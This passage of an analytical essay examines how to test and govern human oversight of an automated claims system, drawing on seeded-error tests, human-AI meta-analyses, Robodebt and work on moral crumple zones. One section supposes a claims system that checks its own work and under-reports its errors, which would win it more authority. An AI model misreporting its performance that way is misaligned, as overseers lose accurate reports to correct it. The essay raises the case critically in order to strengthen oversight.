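Surprisingly, the table also shows that clerks who never see a recommendation make fewer mistakes than clerks who do, at the same official cost. The insurer shouldn't conclude that hiding recommendations would cut the error rate to 3%, because that figure comes from a test in which clerks worked through every file. The logs show that most larger claims now get less than ten seconds, and working through them from scratch would take clerks far more time.

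### Fair tests and recognisable ones

Seeding files with errors deceives employees, so the insurer should tell clerks that it runs such tests and how it will use the results, but not which files are seeded. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that TIP monitored their performance.

The insurer should also be slow to judge individuals. If ten clerks split the 100 files evenly, a clerk who catches two of her ten could have a true catch rate from about 6% to 51%, so disciplining her on that result would be close to arbitrary. The result for the whole desk is far more reliable, and a low catch rate may be due to the length of the queue.

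People also learn to recognise tests. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scenario. For example, a gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would hide it. Such problems affected 65% of images with the item among loose objects in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag. Screeners may look for these flaws instead of weapons, which would raise their scores while making security worse.

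Familiarity has the same effect. Average hit rates at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, although the airport replaced at least 10% of its images annually. The data are not enough to tell whether the screeners became more skilled or learned to recognize the images.

Claims clerks would find their own clues that a file is seeded. The same flooded kitchen might appear twice, or a repair estimate might use last year's prices. The test team can ask experienced clerks to guess which files in a trial batch are seeded, then discard the ones they identify. It should retire a file once most clerks have seen it. If clerks catch 60% of the old files and 20% of new ones, they have learned to recognize the old files.

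A few covert tests provide an independent check. An auditor could submit an invented claim through the insurer's website, so that it passes through every stage a real claim does. Buser and colleagues give another reason to combine covert tests with TIP at airports. Screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe as soon as the software indicates that it contains no projected item.

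A checklist takes less work than all this. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives examples of items one might contain: whether overseers know that people tend to trust machines too much, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. The claims desk could pass on every item and still catch only one error in five. The paper's alternative is to test whether overseers detect and correct bad outputs, but it warns that such tests take substantial expertise, which a small organisation may have to hire.

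### How little a clean sample proves

A sample large enough to estimate common errors can be far too small for rare ones. Suppose an assessor checks 300 of the system's decisions and finds no serious error, such as refusing to pay for repairs to a family's only heating in winter. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in 300 decisions is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the sample rules out only rates above about 1%. A rate just below that would mean nearly 600 serious errors a year among the 60,000 small claims.

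Finding no serious errors in *n* cases rules out serious-error rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the insurer needs about 30,000 cases without a serious error, which would cost $360,000 to check at $12 each. If the assessor found one serious error, she would need about 47,000 cases in total, with no second serious error, to support the same conclusion.

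Time is as much of an obstacle as money. At 1,000 claims a month, 30,000 checks take two and a half years, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model by then. The insurer therefore has to rely on safeguards, such as a daily cap on refusals, to protect against very rare errors.

Estimates of common errors also improve slowly, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. With 400 seeded errors and the same 20% result, the interval would narrow to about 16% to 24%. The narrower interval would not change any decision about the present arrangement, so the insurer would do better to spend the money on fixing that arrangement.

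### What experiments have found

The desk's poor result would not surprise researchers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. It expressed each of 370 comparisons as an effect size, *g*, which is roughly the difference in average performance divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

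Combinations of people and machines performed better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). If the performance measured in the experiments were the only consideration, it would have been better on average to use the better of the two alone.

The average combines very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). On tasks where people chose from fixed options, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). On tasks where they created something, such as text or images, the effect was positive but could have been due to chance.

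One research team used the same screen and pool of volunteers for different tasks, which makes the pattern easier to see. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and both together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

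The clerks at the claims desk err less often than the system when they work alone, so on this evidence the desk should have done well. But volunteers in an experiment look at their cases, whereas most of the clerks had stopped opening files and so weren't using their judgement.

More recent research mostly confirms the average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. Without eight outliers, it shrinks to −0.20 but is still clearly negative.

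Some details have changed since 2024, when explanations of the AI's answers made no significant difference. In the newer studies, people given explanations improved more over their unaided performance than people without them. The earlier gain in cases where people outperformed the AI is also less certain, because the newer combinations did not beat people by a wide margin there. Combinations did better where people and AI handled separate parts of the task, which only three of the earlier experiments had tried. On the claims desk, the system might check the cover while a clerk values the damage.

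These details are worth following up but are not firm findings. Vaccaro and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company matched 83% of the decisions on which papers to include after a full reading.

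Medical research has produced similar findings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using AI did not always outperform AI alone in studies that tested both. AI assistance improved the quality of medical documents, but about 26% to 36% of them contained factual errors. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

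It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a real office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI at work has barely begun. The experiments give the insurer good reason to doubt that approval helps, but it can learn only from its own test that the joint error rate is 4.95%.

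### When oversight works

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS warns, as Green does in his survey of oversight policies, that simply adding a human overseer is unlikely to prevent harm. It calls oversight "effective" only if the person's involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The claims desk only just meets this standard, with 20 fewer mistakes a year.

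The paper lists assumptions that organisations tend to make without checking. One is that a system will hand over unusual cases, but it may fail to detect them or have no mechanism for passing them on. Another is that people feel free to disagree with the system, but an operator may fear the consequences of overriding it when it was right.

The EDPS says that oversight needs people with relevant expertise, enough time to react, the means to change the result, and an employer that doesn't press them to hurry. Training should include examples of the system's failures, because research has found that seeing them reduces blind trust. The insurer could use its retired seeded files for this.

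It also recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews important decisions. The second reviewer may see the first one's answer, or both may judge the case independently so that the first doesn't influence the second. If two clerks at the claims desk each caught 20% of errors independently, together they would catch 36%. But if either could change the recommendation, they would also make nearly twice as many correct recommendations wrong as a single clerk would, and the joint error rate would rise to about 5.1%, slightly worse than the system alone. A second clerk would help only if somebody examined the claims on which the two disagreed. In practice, the clerks would also miss many of the same errors, so they would catch fewer than 36%.

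EDPS draws on other people's research and has not tested its measures together. It cites one study in which explanations reduced overreliance and another in which they increased it. Its recommendations are sensible to try, and a seeded test before and after each change would show whether they work.

### What averages hide

A random sample of 1,000 claims includes only about 100 from the tenth of customers with the 14% error rate, so the interval around that rate runs from about 9% to 22%. EDPS warns that errors in such groups can go unnoticed when an organisation checks only a sample. The insurer can instead take 500 claims from that group and 500 from everyone else, which narrows the interval to about 11% to 17%. It must then weight the results to estimate the overall error rate, because the sample would contain 90 errors in 1,000, or 9% instead of 5%.

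The catch rate can also differ between groups. Suppose a tenth of the seeded files belonged to the customers whom the system served worst. If clerks caught 2% of the errors in those files and 22% in the rest, the overall rate would still be 20%, but the clerks would give those customers almost no protection.

Counting errors also treats them all as equal. Suppose 95 of the 100 seeded errors would each have cost $1,000 and the other five $50,000 each. If the clerks caught 20 of the $1,000 errors and none of the $50,000 ones, they would have caught 20% of the errors but prevented only about 6% of the losses. The insurer should therefore seed extra severe cases and report them separately. This would show whether anybody notices severe errors, though not how often they occur.

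An average over ordinary weeks is an even poorer guide to a bad week. EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Similarly, clerks at the claims desk reach the right outcome on 99% of claims when the system is right and on 20% when it is wrong. If a faulty update raised the system's error rate to 30% for a week, the joint error rate would be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.247, or almost 25%, unless the clerks noticed that something had changed.

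An insurer's clerks might well notice if the system's errors rose from five in a hundred claims to thirty, because frequent errors are easier to spot, especially if they look alike. The insurer can find out with a drill in which the test team seeds a burst of similar errors one morning and measures how long a clerk takes to raise the alarm. It can then switch the system off for a day to see whether clerks can still decide claims from scratch and how many they get through.

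## Who answers for the decisions and for the review

Suppose the claims system wrongly refuses a $3,000 claim for storm damage and a clerk approves the refusal in eight seconds. If clerks on this desk miss four out of five seeded errors, the mistake probably comes from how the desk works and not only from her carelessness. A manager could still easily treat it as hers, because her name is on the record and she had the right to change the outcome.

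### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares misplaced blame in automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the system may absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. No instrument showed them the water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. A filter had been clogging for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

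Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The manufacturer knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

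Elish argues that in both cases designers and managers shared control of the system but not the blame. US aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software may control it for most of the flight.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of the fault except patients' reports of pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The lesson for an insurer is to investigate an incident before naming a culprit.

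Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. She also studies public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 did make real mistakes.

### Could this person have decided otherwise?

To avoid creating a moral crumple zone, a reviewer should ask whether each person involved had the information, time, skill and power to decide differently. If one of these was missing, whoever controlled it shares the responsibility.

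| Condition | Question about the clerk | Who answers if it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Did her screen show the evidence that the refusal was wrong? | Whoever designed the screen |
| Time | Did her queue leave time to open the file? | Whoever set the staffing |
| Skill | Had she learned to judge storm damage, and kept in practice? | Whoever ran the training |
| Power | Could she change the outcome without a reprimand for slowness? | Whoever set her targets |

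The test can also count against the clerk. Chiodo and colleagues cite a similar list of conditions for effective oversight, which includes intentions that match the purpose of the oversight and the self-control to act on one's judgement. A trained clerk who had 15 minutes for the claim and spent them chatting should answer for the result.

The same test applies to Ruth Hallam, the accountable owner. If she can't hire clerks, refuse a supplier's update or switch the system off, naming her in the register only creates another crumple zone higher up. The insurer should either give her those powers or name somebody who has them.

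Closer cooperation between people and machines can make blame harder to assign. Chiodo and colleagues find that arrangements that make a decision easier to explain also make responsibility for it harder to attribute. If a clerk and the system pass a claim back and forth six times, a reviewer can see more of the reasoning than if the clerk only approves the result. But if the decision is wrong, the clerk and the system may each have contributed part of the mistake.

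### How Robodebt removed the human checks

Australia's Robodebt scheme recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019. The government removed most of the officials who might have caught mistakes, and the people affected had to prove that the government was wrong. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with their employers' tax records and treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. According to the Commission's overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to give details.

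Under Robodebt, a mismatch could become a debt without an investigation. The first plan covered 866,857 mismatches, which would have taken 43 years to investigate at the old rate. The department wrote to each person, asking her to go online and explain the difference. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain it or confirmed her employer's figure, the system spread her income evenly over the period and calculated a debt. The department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters.

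Averaging gave wrong answers because the law based benefits on the income a person actually received each fortnight. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Her employer would report $13,000. That averages $500 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights, so the system could treat her as having earned that much in every fortnight when she had no income.

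Human Services officials designed the scheme, and Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed to its development on 20 February 2015. The document he signed mentioned that the law would have to change. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the measure on 25 March. By then the proposal no longer mentioned averaging and stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The ministers had formal authority to approve the scheme, but officials controlled what most of them knew about it.

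### The warnings and the review that failed

The government received several warnings. The first two rows of the table draw on the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), and the rest on the Commission's overview.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials removed averaging from the text of the proposal |
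| 2014 | Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from a manual calculation | Development continued |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Services, which represents community services, complained of inaccurate debts and unfair penalties | Ministers defended the scheme |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging | The department never had the draft finalised or acted on it |
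| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | In November, the government stopped raising debts on that basis alone |

An outside review in 2017 made matters worse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, examined the scheme. Social Services first gave him only a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. Human Services contributed much to his report, which concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report against their critics.

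The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's page that cites the Commission, puts the scheme's net cost at A$565 million.

Few individuals have had to answer for this. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the proposal was being prepared. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither for prosecution, because there was too little admissible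 evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether the law must change, and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Commission's view that "periodic independent audits should supplement the accountability of decision making".

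According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. By 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission considered the government to have implemented the reforms to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. It made no further recommendations because it thought these measures should prevent similar corrupt conduct. On automation itself, the government initially promised only to consider a legal framework and an auditing body.

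Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of schemes like Robodebt. The Royal Commission itself thought that preventing a repetition would depend on the will of the government of the day.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green's survey of 41 oversight policies suggests that keeping a person in the process can give false reassurance, even though Robodebt might seem to show that governments should always do so. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency can often satisfy them by adding a person. Policymakers rarely cite evidence that this person will improve anything. When they do cite research, they usually do so to warn that people rely too much on algorithms.

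Oversight that people can't reliably perform makes a faulty algorithm look safe. It also lets agencies and suppliers pass the blame for mistakes to junior staff, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

Green proposes "institutional oversight" for high-stakes decisions. Under his proposal, an agency must justify the algorithm in writing and get public approval. It must show that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the oversight works. The agency may not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with a person in charge.

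One reply to Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is that "human oversight" covers very different kinds of work. The staff who did this work before Robodebt gathered their own evidence rather than approving debts a machine had raised. The Royal Commission, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people could also add something when they were better at the task than the machine. This limits Green's claim but leaves his remedy intact, since an agency could offer such results as evidence.

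Another reply is that institutions fail too. A Cabinet committee approved Robodebt and the Ombudsman cleared it, but neither held the kind of public review that Green proposes. The Royal Commission thought that a law to permit averaging would certainly have met parliamentary and public opposition, so an honest public justification might have stopped the scheme. Green's remedy depends on officials being honest, because the public can't object to a method that officials leave out of their justification.

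Prior approval can also delay improvements. If a new system got 2% of the claims desk's larger claims wrong and clerks working from scratch got 3% wrong, waiting a year for approval would mean 400 extra mistakes. It therefore makes sense to reserve the full procedure for high-stakes decisions, as Green does.

The most practical objection to approval before adoption is that it can't account for later changes. A public panel could have approved the claims desk on the assumption that clerks catch 40% of errors, and a year later the clerks could have stopped opening files. Green's demand for evidence is persuasive, but the evidence has to be renewed after adoption.

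### Who should conduct the review

Somebody therefore has to test the arrangement repeatedly, and that person must be hard to mislead or ignore. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's guidance on bank models, "effective challenge" requires expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change.

A reviewer who lacks expertise, independence or influence can fail even if she has the other two. Without expertise, she may accept a supplier's explanation that makes no sense. Without independence, she may avoid looking for a fault in her own work. Without influence, she may give correct advice that changes nothing, as the lawyers who advised against averaging in 2014 did.

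Nobody close to the claims desk has all three qualities.

| Candidate | What they offer | Why they shouldn't lead the review |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Detailed knowledge of the model | It may earn more if the system settles more claims |
| Ruth Hallam | Knowledge of the desk and authority over it | She would be judging her own arrangement |
| The clerks | Experience of where recommendations go wrong | A higher limit could cost them their jobs |
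| Internal auditors | No stake in the $500 limit | They may know little about claims or software |

A workable team might have a leader from the insurer's risk department, a claims assessor from another office and an engineer who didn't build or buy the system. The leader should report to someone senior to Hallam. Under SR 26-2, internal auditors separately check that this kind of work is rigorous, without repeating it. The Federal Reserve also stresses that the quality of a model's validation depends on its rigour rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation, so moving a timid reviewer to a separate department would achieve little.

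People with a conflict of interest should still give evidence. The clerks may want to protect their jobs and also be right that the system misreads storm claims. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, reports that an assistant director had reservations about the lack of testing in 2014, and that other public servants felt silenced when they raised concerns. The Royal Commission recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff. The reviewer can test the clerks' claim on a random sample of storm files that she draws herself.

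A supplier may refuse to reveal its code or data. The Federal Reserve advises banks to validate the models they buy anyway and to keep comparing their output with real outcomes. The insurer can do the same, because it doesn't need the code to count wrong refusals.

Reviewers can have conflicts of interest too, for example if they helped set the original limit. They should declare these conflicts and step aside. When the head of the National Anti-Corruption Commission had a conflict involving one of the six people referred, a deputy carried out the investigation.

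### How far AI can help review its own authority

AI could save the reviewer a lot of reading by sorting a year of logs, grouping customers' appeals by cause or finding every refusal that relied on a particular clause. A person can check such results against the files. The risk is greater when the reviewer uses an AI system's judgement as the evidence for how much authority that system should have.

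Anthropic faced this difficulty in its September 2026 index of the share of its AI research and development led by its Claude models. The index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. A constant bias in Claude's favor could hardly explain the rise, because the February figure was so low. But the ratings could have become more generous over time, or been inaccurate for newer kinds of work. People could help rule out these errors by rating a random sample of work from both months without seeing the models' ratings.

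The claims desk would have a worse problem if its system checked its own work. Suppose the system rechecked all 40,000 larger claims and repeated 80% of its original mistakes. It would report only 400 of the 2,000 errors, a rate of 1%. Clerks working from scratch err in 3% of cases, so under the cost rule the system could then settle claims of any size. A different supplier's model might repeat only half the mistakes, but the reported rate would be 2.5%, still below the clerks' 3%, and the outcome would be the same.

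A small human check would expose the error. If the system flagged only those 400 claims, the other 39,600 would contain 1,600 mistakes. An assessor who examined 300 of the other claims at random would find about 12 mistakes. The insurer can use AI to search and sort, but people should choose the sample, determine the right outcome for each claim in it, and decide beforehand which results would change the system's authority.

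### Notice, appeal and appeals as evidence

Customers can supply evidence that neither the system nor the clerks have, but only if they know a decision may be wrong. Robodebt's letters didn't explain how the department had calculated a debt. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that recipients therefore couldn't judge whether the debt was correct, and could challenge it only with great difficulty. Some letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, yet the scheme's designers let the system treat silence as grounds for a debt.

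The Royal Commission recommended that departments explain in plain language when and how they use automated decisions, provide a clear path to review, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that the welfare agency generally suspend recovery of a debt while someone disputes it.

A useful refusal letter from the claims desk would state that an automated system made the decision, which facts and policy clause it relied on, and how to reach a person who can reverse it. "Your claim does not meet our criteria" gives the customer nothing to correct. If the letter instead says "We refused your claim because the damage occurred on 3 May and your cover began on 5 May", she can reply that the storm was on 6 May.

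Appeals understate the error rate and can also hide unfairness. Suppose the 10% of customers with the 14% error rate win 60 appeals a year on small claims and everyone else wins 540.

| Customers | Small claims | Errors | Successful appeals | Appeals won per 100 claims | Share of errors reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-served tenth | 6,000 | 840 | 60 | 1 | 7% |
| Everyone else | 54,000 | 2,160 | 540 | 1 | 25% |

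The first group suffers more than three times as many errors per claim as the second and gets far fewer of them corrected. A manager who looked only at appeals would think the system served both groups equally well. To detect the difference, the reviewer must also reopen a random sample of decisions that nobody contested.

The reasons for successful appeals are more informative than their number. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, set aside some Robodebt debts because income averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. It could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which might have settled the question. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients couldn't easily learn of them. The Royal Commission recommended that officials tell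 senior staff about significant decisions and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

An insurer should likewise treat a successful appeal as a sign that many other files may have the same error. If ten customers win appeals because the system misread the same storm clause, the reviewer should search for every refusal based on that clause. If she finds 400, the insurer should reopen them all without waiting for the customers to appeal.

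### Questions for the claims desk's file

An outside examiner, such as a regulator, would start from what the insurer had written down. She might ask the following questions.

1. **Who approved the $500 limit, and what did they know?** The register names Hallam as the accountable owner and records the sample of 1,000 past claims, but it doesn't name the person who approved the limit.
2. **Who allowed clerks to approve 34,000 larger claims in under ten seconds each?** If nobody did, when did a manager first notice?
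3. **Could the clerks have decided otherwise?** The file should contain their workloads, training records and performance targets, and pictures of the screen they used.
4. **Could Hallam have changed the arrangement?** The examiner would look for her authority over staffing, software updates and the decision to switch the system off.
5. **Who saw the result when clerks caught only 20 of 100 seeded errors?** She would want the date, the names and what each person did next.
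6. **Which warnings did the insurer receive, and who closed them?** These include concerns from staff and legal advice that never got beyond a draft.
7. **Who chose the reviewer, and did anyone overrule her?** The file should include her original findings as well as the version that managers accepted.
8. **Which findings came from an AI system?** For each one, the examiner would ask to see the sample that a person had checked.
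9. **What did the refused customers receive?** She would read some actual letters and telephone the number on them.
10. **When an appeal succeeded, did the insurer look for the same mistake elsewhere?** The best evidence would be payments to customers who had never complained.

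## Deciding on a change and carrying it out

The insurer has found in its review that the clerks' approval of larger claims prevents only about 20 mistakes a year. It can renew the allocation, or extend, narrow or withdraw the system's authority. It can also leave that authority unchanged and redesign what the clerks do.

| Result | Example on the claims desk | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
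| Renew | The $500 limit stays for another six months | New measurements within the range that the reviewers set beforehand |
| Extend | The system settles windscreen claims alone | A successful trial on those claims and a tested way back |
| Narrow | The system pays small claims, but clerks decide refusals | Evidence of harm from automated refusals |
| Withdraw | Clerks decide every claim from scratch | For a short pause, one serious incident; for a permanent change, proof that clerks would do better |
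| Redesign the human step | Clerks spend ten minutes on each larger claim | A measured fall in errors that is worth its cost |

Renewal also needs evidence, and a year without complaints doesn't justify it, because most customers with a wrong outcome never complain. Withdrawal may do less good than people expect. If clerks took back all the small claims, the insurer would spend $550 for each error prevented, more than any of those claims is worth.

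### Evidence for extending and restricting authority

Many managers would, with good reason, demand strong evidence before giving a system more authority and much less before taking some away. If the insurer extends a system's authority by mistake, the system can repeat one error across thousands of claims, and the insurer can't quickly reverse the change if the clerks have left. Restricting the system by mistake often only adds some handling work.

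A simple calculation shows when this asymmetry makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a change is an improvement, *G* the gain if it is and *H* the harm if it isn't. The change is worth making when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means

*p* > *H* / (*G* + *H*).

Suppose an extension would earn the insurer $40,000 a year if it worked and cost it $160,000 if it failed. The insurer should go ahead only if it is more than 80% confident of success. But if it could detect the failure and reverse the change within three months, the loss would be only $40,000, and anything above 50% would be enough. The standard of proof should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could do before somebody reverses it. An extension often needs the higher standard, but a restriction that closes a department may need it too.

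Too much caution can also waste money and add mistakes. The desk handles 5,000 windscreen claims a year, and the system gets 1 in 200 of them wrong. Suppose clerks checked each one carefully, at $8 for ten minutes' work, caught 70% of the errors and wrongly changed 1% of the correct recommendations. They would correct about 18 errors and introduce about 50. Each year that the insurer waited for better evidence before letting the system settle these claims, it would spend $40,000 on checking and make about 32 more mistakes.

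If restricting a system's authority requires little evidence and extending it requires a lot, chance alone will reduce that authority over time. Suppose a false alarm leads the insurer to restrict the system after a year, and gathering the evidence to restore its authority takes six months. If this cycle repeats, the system will spend a third of its time under restrictions even though its performance never got worse.

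The insurer can avoid this by setting different rules for pauses and lasting changes. Hallam could suspend automated decisions after a single serious incident, because a few days of extra handling is a small burden. To keep the suspension for more than a month, or to extend the system's authority, she would have to show that the desk does better with the change.

### What each approval is worth

In its accounts, the insurer charges $12 for each claim that a clerk handles. The reviewer finds that the clerks spend only 2,500 of their 10,000 paid hours on approvals. They spend the rest mostly answering customers' calls, which the insurer would have to pay for anyway. An approval therefore costs $3, and the cost of preventing each error falls from the earlier figure of $22,000 to $6,000.

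The table compares each option for the 40,000 larger claims against having no approval step. It leaves out the system's cost of $1 per claim because the insurer would keep running the system with or without an approval step.

| Arrangement | Cost per claim | Cost per year | Errors prevented per year | Cost per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present approval | $3 | $120,000 | 20 | $6,000 |
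| Careful approval | $8 | $320,000 | 1,020 | $314 |
| Full human decision | $12 | $480,000 | 800 | $600 |

In "careful approval", a clerk spends ten minutes with the file and catches 70% of the system's errors. Every error on these claims costs at least $500, so careful approval is worth its $314. On these figures, full human decisions cost more and prevent fewer errors, so they are the worse choice however expensive an error is. The present approvals are worse than no approval unless the average error costs more than $6,000.

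The next table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, before another arrangement became cheaper overall. It assumes that errors on larger claims cost $1,000 on average.

| Number | Present estimate | Turning point | Best arrangement beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks' catch rate | 70% | Below 51% | Full human decision |
| Correct recommendations that clerks spoil | 1% | Above 2% | Full human decision |
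| Cost of a careful approval | $8 | Above $17.50 | Full human decision |
| System's error rate | 5% | Below 2.5% | No approval |
| System's error rate | 5% | Above 8.3% | Full human decision |
| Average cost of an error | $1,000 | Below $314 | No approval |

The $8 could double without changing the answer, so the insurer should worry more about the two figures for the clerks. Nobody has measured the 70%, and clerks who study files more closely may also find more reasons to change correct recommendations.

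Careful approval also requires two or three more clerks. At ten minutes each, 40,000 approvals take about 6,700 hours a year, 4,200 more than clerks spend on them now. If the insurer orders careful approval without hiring them, its current clerks will probably go back to spending ten seconds on each claim to keep up with the queue.

In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, Wang (2026) modelled the screening of 10,000 women by two radiologists, by one radiologist with AI, and by AI alone. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist with AI saved $316,090 and gained 15.9 years of healthy life, while AI alone gained 72.0 years but cost $1.35 million more. Moving from one radiologist with AI to AI alone therefore costs about $30,000 for each extra healthy year. At a threshold of $50,000 per healthy year, AI alone had a more than 75%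 chance of being the most cost-effective option.

Wang nevertheless recommends a phased approach that keeps a radiologist, citing the higher costs and false alarms of AI alone. That may be wise, since the results are projected from other studies, not measured in a trial in Singapore. But if the model is right, keeping the radiologist means losing 56 years of healthy life. The result depended most on specificity, the share of healthy women that each arrangement correctly clears.

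### Is a nominal overseer worse than none?

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) offer a general explanation for why the present approvals have little value. They argue that people are worst at monitoring systems that work well enough to earn their trust but still make serious mistakes. The danger is greatest with these systems because people watch a system closely when it often fails, and their inattention does little harm when it almost never fails.

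People who supervise automated systems face what has been called the control problem, which has four parts. They may be unable to follow what a fast or complex system is doing. They can't keep their attention for long on a screen where little happens. They come to assume that the system is right, and they lose the skills they would need to take over. Research on aviation, shipping, driving and industrial plants suggests that the problem affects experts as much as novices, and that training helps little. Adding another person to monitor the system may not help either, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task.

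Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an organisation generally shouldn't hand a high-stakes decision to a system unless the system makes considerably fewer errors than a skilled person. They prefer to divide a decision into parts, automate only the parts that a machine does almost perfectly, and leave people with demanding work of their own. A person who only watches the machine adds little safety, although managers may rely on her as a safeguard.

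New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation handles about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it planned a system that could accept simple claims but couldn't decline any. The system would check that a form was complete, identify the type of accident, and estimate from 12 million past claims whether staff would accept the new one. Staff would decide the rest. A software error could cost the corporation money but couldn't wrongly decline an injured person's claim. The claims desk could narrow its system's authority in the same way.

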